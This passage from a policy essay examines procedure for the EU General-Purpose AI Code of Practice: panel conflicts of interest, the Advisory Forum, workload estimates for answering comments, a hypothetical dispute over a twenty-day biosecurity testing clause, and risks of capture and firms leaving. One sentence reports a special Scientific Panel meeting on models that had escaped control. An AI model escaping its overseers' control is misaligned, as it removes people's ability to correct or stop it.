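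Four members of the Panel also have a conflict of interest, because they helped to write the Code as chairs or vice-chairs. Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald are named in both the European Commission's list of members and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They would have to stand aside, which leaves 56 members. The Panel's dependence on the AI Office is harder to avoid, because the Office helps to run the Panel's secretariat and organised the drafting of the Code, and the Commission picks the members for each task. Choosing three members by lot for each appeal would help, as would having the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which shares the secretariat, handle the paperwork alone.

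Most of the Panel's expertise is technical. Its members could assess whether a test for biological risk makes sense, but they are less suited to judging Lagodinsky's complaint that the energy clause contradicts the Act. Appeals on points of law would need at least one lawyer.

The Panel could also help trigger provisional measures. If a majority of its members agree, it can already send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU (Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026)). On 9 October it held a special meeting on models that had escaped control. Members who had called for an emergency clause should not later hear an appeal against it.

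The Advisory Forum would make a poor judge of appeals, because its 174 members include companies and the standards bodies. It gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them and has to meet only twice a year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). An appellant might therefore wait six months for a hearing. The Forum also has its own balance problem. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the total.

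The Forum could still be useful earlier in the process. The drafters could ask it which groups had not commented, or whether an objection from patients, publishers or small firms had support from an important part of that group. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November, and has been considering AI companions and AI agents as subjects for advice. It can set up sub-groups, so it could create one for the Code.

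### How much work the replies would take

Suppose a draft attracts 1,200 comments, a little fewer than the 1,288 on EN 18286. The secretariat sorts them into 300 distinct issues, and objectors dispute the answers to 30 of them.

| Task | Number | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the comments | 1,200 | 10 minutes | 200 |
| Answer the distinct issues | 300 | 2 hours | 600 |
| Deal with disputed answers | 30 | 10 hours | 300 |
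| **Total** | | | **1,100** |

Ten people who each spend 30 hours a week on this would need a little under four weeks. If they skipped the sorting and answered all 1,200 comments separately, they would need 2,400 hours for the replies and 300 for the disputes, or nine weeks in total, and the 900 extra replies would contain nothing new.

The assumption about duplicates is reasonable. Ecma's editors reduced about 3,500 comments on Office Open XML to 1,027 issues, and the same ratio here would give about 350 issues, which adds only two days. The number of disputes matters much more, because 100 contested answers would raise the total to 1,800 hours, or six weeks. There could easily be that many, since the European draft on risk management alone drew more than 400 reconsideration requests.

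These figures also count only hours of work. A specialist may be away, and an objector needs time to read a reply. Six weeks for the answers allows for these delays, with some slack.

This work needs enough people, however. The thirteen chairs of the EU Code did it unpaid. At ten hours a week each, they would have needed more than eight weeks to do 1,100 hours of work, and they published the second draft three weeks after comments on the first had closed. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, so ten full-time staff would have been more than a quarter of it. The safety chapter's chairs had asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100.

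### Three signatories object

Suppose a code has twelve signatories, and on 1 March 2027 its drafters propose a revision. The new clause 15 would require a developer to give an outside laboratory twenty working days to test whether each new model, and each major model update, gives users help with biological weapons. Comments close on 29 March.

On 24 March three signatories file a joint objection. They say that twenty days would delay the security fixes they ship with updates, and they propose five instead. They attach records of nine past releases. In eight, their own automated tests found everything that the outside laboratory found, and in the ninth the tests missed something. The records show which dangerous questions the models could answer, so the secretariat keeps them confidential and publishes only a summary of these counts. The objection is number 87, and a biosecurity charity's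 request for thirty days is number 91.

The drafters publish their answers on 10 May. They accept number 87 in part, cutting the period to ten days for major updates and letting security fixes go out at once. They keep twenty days for new models because the one problem the automated tests missed was the most serious. They reject number 91 because the laboratories told them most of the useful results arrive in the first three weeks.

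On 24 May the three firms reply that the drafters have overlooked how few laboratories can do this work, and that a twenty-day test might therefore not begin for two months. This point is specific and new, and three of twelve is a quarter, so the opposition is sustained on both grounds. A meeting on 2 June, with public minutes, doesn't settle the disagreement. On 7 June the drafters record the opposition, explain why they are going ahead and send the text to the public authority.

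The authority adopts the update on 21 June, sixteen weeks after publication. Everything except the twenty-day period takes effect in the ordinary way. Two developers plan to release new models that summer, so the authority brings in that period as a provisional measure that expires on 21 December.

The three firms appeal on 28 June. The panel reads the log and the confidential records and rules on 28 July. It finds that the drafters had good grounds for not relying on automated tests but never dealt with the queue at the laboratories, and it returns only the second point to them. On 11 August the drafters propose that if no approved laboratory can start within ten working days, the authority's own evaluators must do the test. The authority agrees on 8 September and makes the clause permanent. One late question, whether a laboratory may test a model remotely, is still open, and its answer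 is due on 21 June 2028, as recorded in the log.

The objectors got a faster route for security fixes and a limit on the waiting time, but not five days. Suspending the whole update during the appeal would have delayed every other clause by eleven weeks. A vote among the signatories would have been even riskier. Under the ISO and IEC thresholds, a draft can pass with exactly a quarter of the votes against it, so a fourth opposing firm could have defeated the entire text.

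The update still needs signatures. Two of the three objectors sign, and the third refuses. The law still applies to the refuser, so it has to show the authority in some other way that its testing is good enough.

### Capture, discretion, floods and departures

The public log will not prevent capture on its own. Large developers can pay people to read every disposition, propose polished text and appeal. Drafters also need information that developers have, so the two will talk privately whatever the rules say. The log makes that influence easier to trace, because each change to a clause should lead back to a numbered comment. If a change came from a meeting, the log should include the minutes, as the AI Office could have arranged for its developer workshops. Critics can then point to any change with no recorded origin.

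Capture can also happen before anyone comments, when a few people decide what the draft will cover, and the procedure does little about that. The authority could pay some outsiders to take part from the beginning. Reviewers could also check developers' claims more often, since an unchecked confidential file contains only what the developer chose to include. According to Uuk, civil society groups and several researchers complained in an open letter in November that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

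Someone also has to judge when an objection has been answered, and no definition removes that discretion. The IETF's chairs had a detailed theory of consensus and still reported "roughly 7/10" without showing how they got there. Under the procedure here, the chair has to publish the main objections with the answer to each, and the panel can send a bad answer back. Grouping comments also involves discretion, though less obviously, because a secretariat can hide an awkward argument by grouping it with a similar but weaker one. Commenters have only a week to correct a grouping, but doing so takes just one email.

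The procedure will not settle every disagreement. Reasonable people can hear the same evidence and differ about whether twenty days of testing is worth the delay. The procedure can only ensure that a public official makes the decision and puts the reasons on record.

Grouping deals with a flood of identical messages, but AI-written comments that all differ take longer to handle. At ten minutes each, 10,000 of them would take ten people five and a half weeks just to sort. Software can pick out the duplicates, but a person should still read the rest. The drafters can also limit each organisation to one submission, as the AI Office did, and ask for its ten most important points in order. This will annoy experts who have more than ten good points, but they can raise the others at the next review or persuade a colleague to submit them.

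The hardest objection is that companies will leave, or will threaten to. So far the EU has responded by making things harder for developers that don't sign the Code. They must explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. The European Commission warns that they may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. These burdens are real, but Meta accepted them in 2025, and a company with enough lawyers may think them worth accepting to avoid one expensive clause.

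A separate appeal for each clause somewhat weakens the threat to reject the whole code, because a firm that objects to clause 15 can appeal that clause instead. The authority must also stop signatories from remaining on an old version indefinitely. It could give six months' notice that the old text will no longer count as adequate evidence of compliance. In the EU, this would require the Commission to revise its assessment of the Code, which it has never done.

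How much weight a firm's threat to leave a code carries depends on what the authority can impose in its place. The Commission can write common rules under the EU AI Act, but that is a drastic remedy for one weak clause. Australia's Commissioner could replace the rules for a single section of an industry, and even that took her almost nineteen months. An authority that wants firms to take this power seriously should draft its own version of the most contested clauses during the negotiations, so that it can publish a replacement in weeks if firms leave over one of them.
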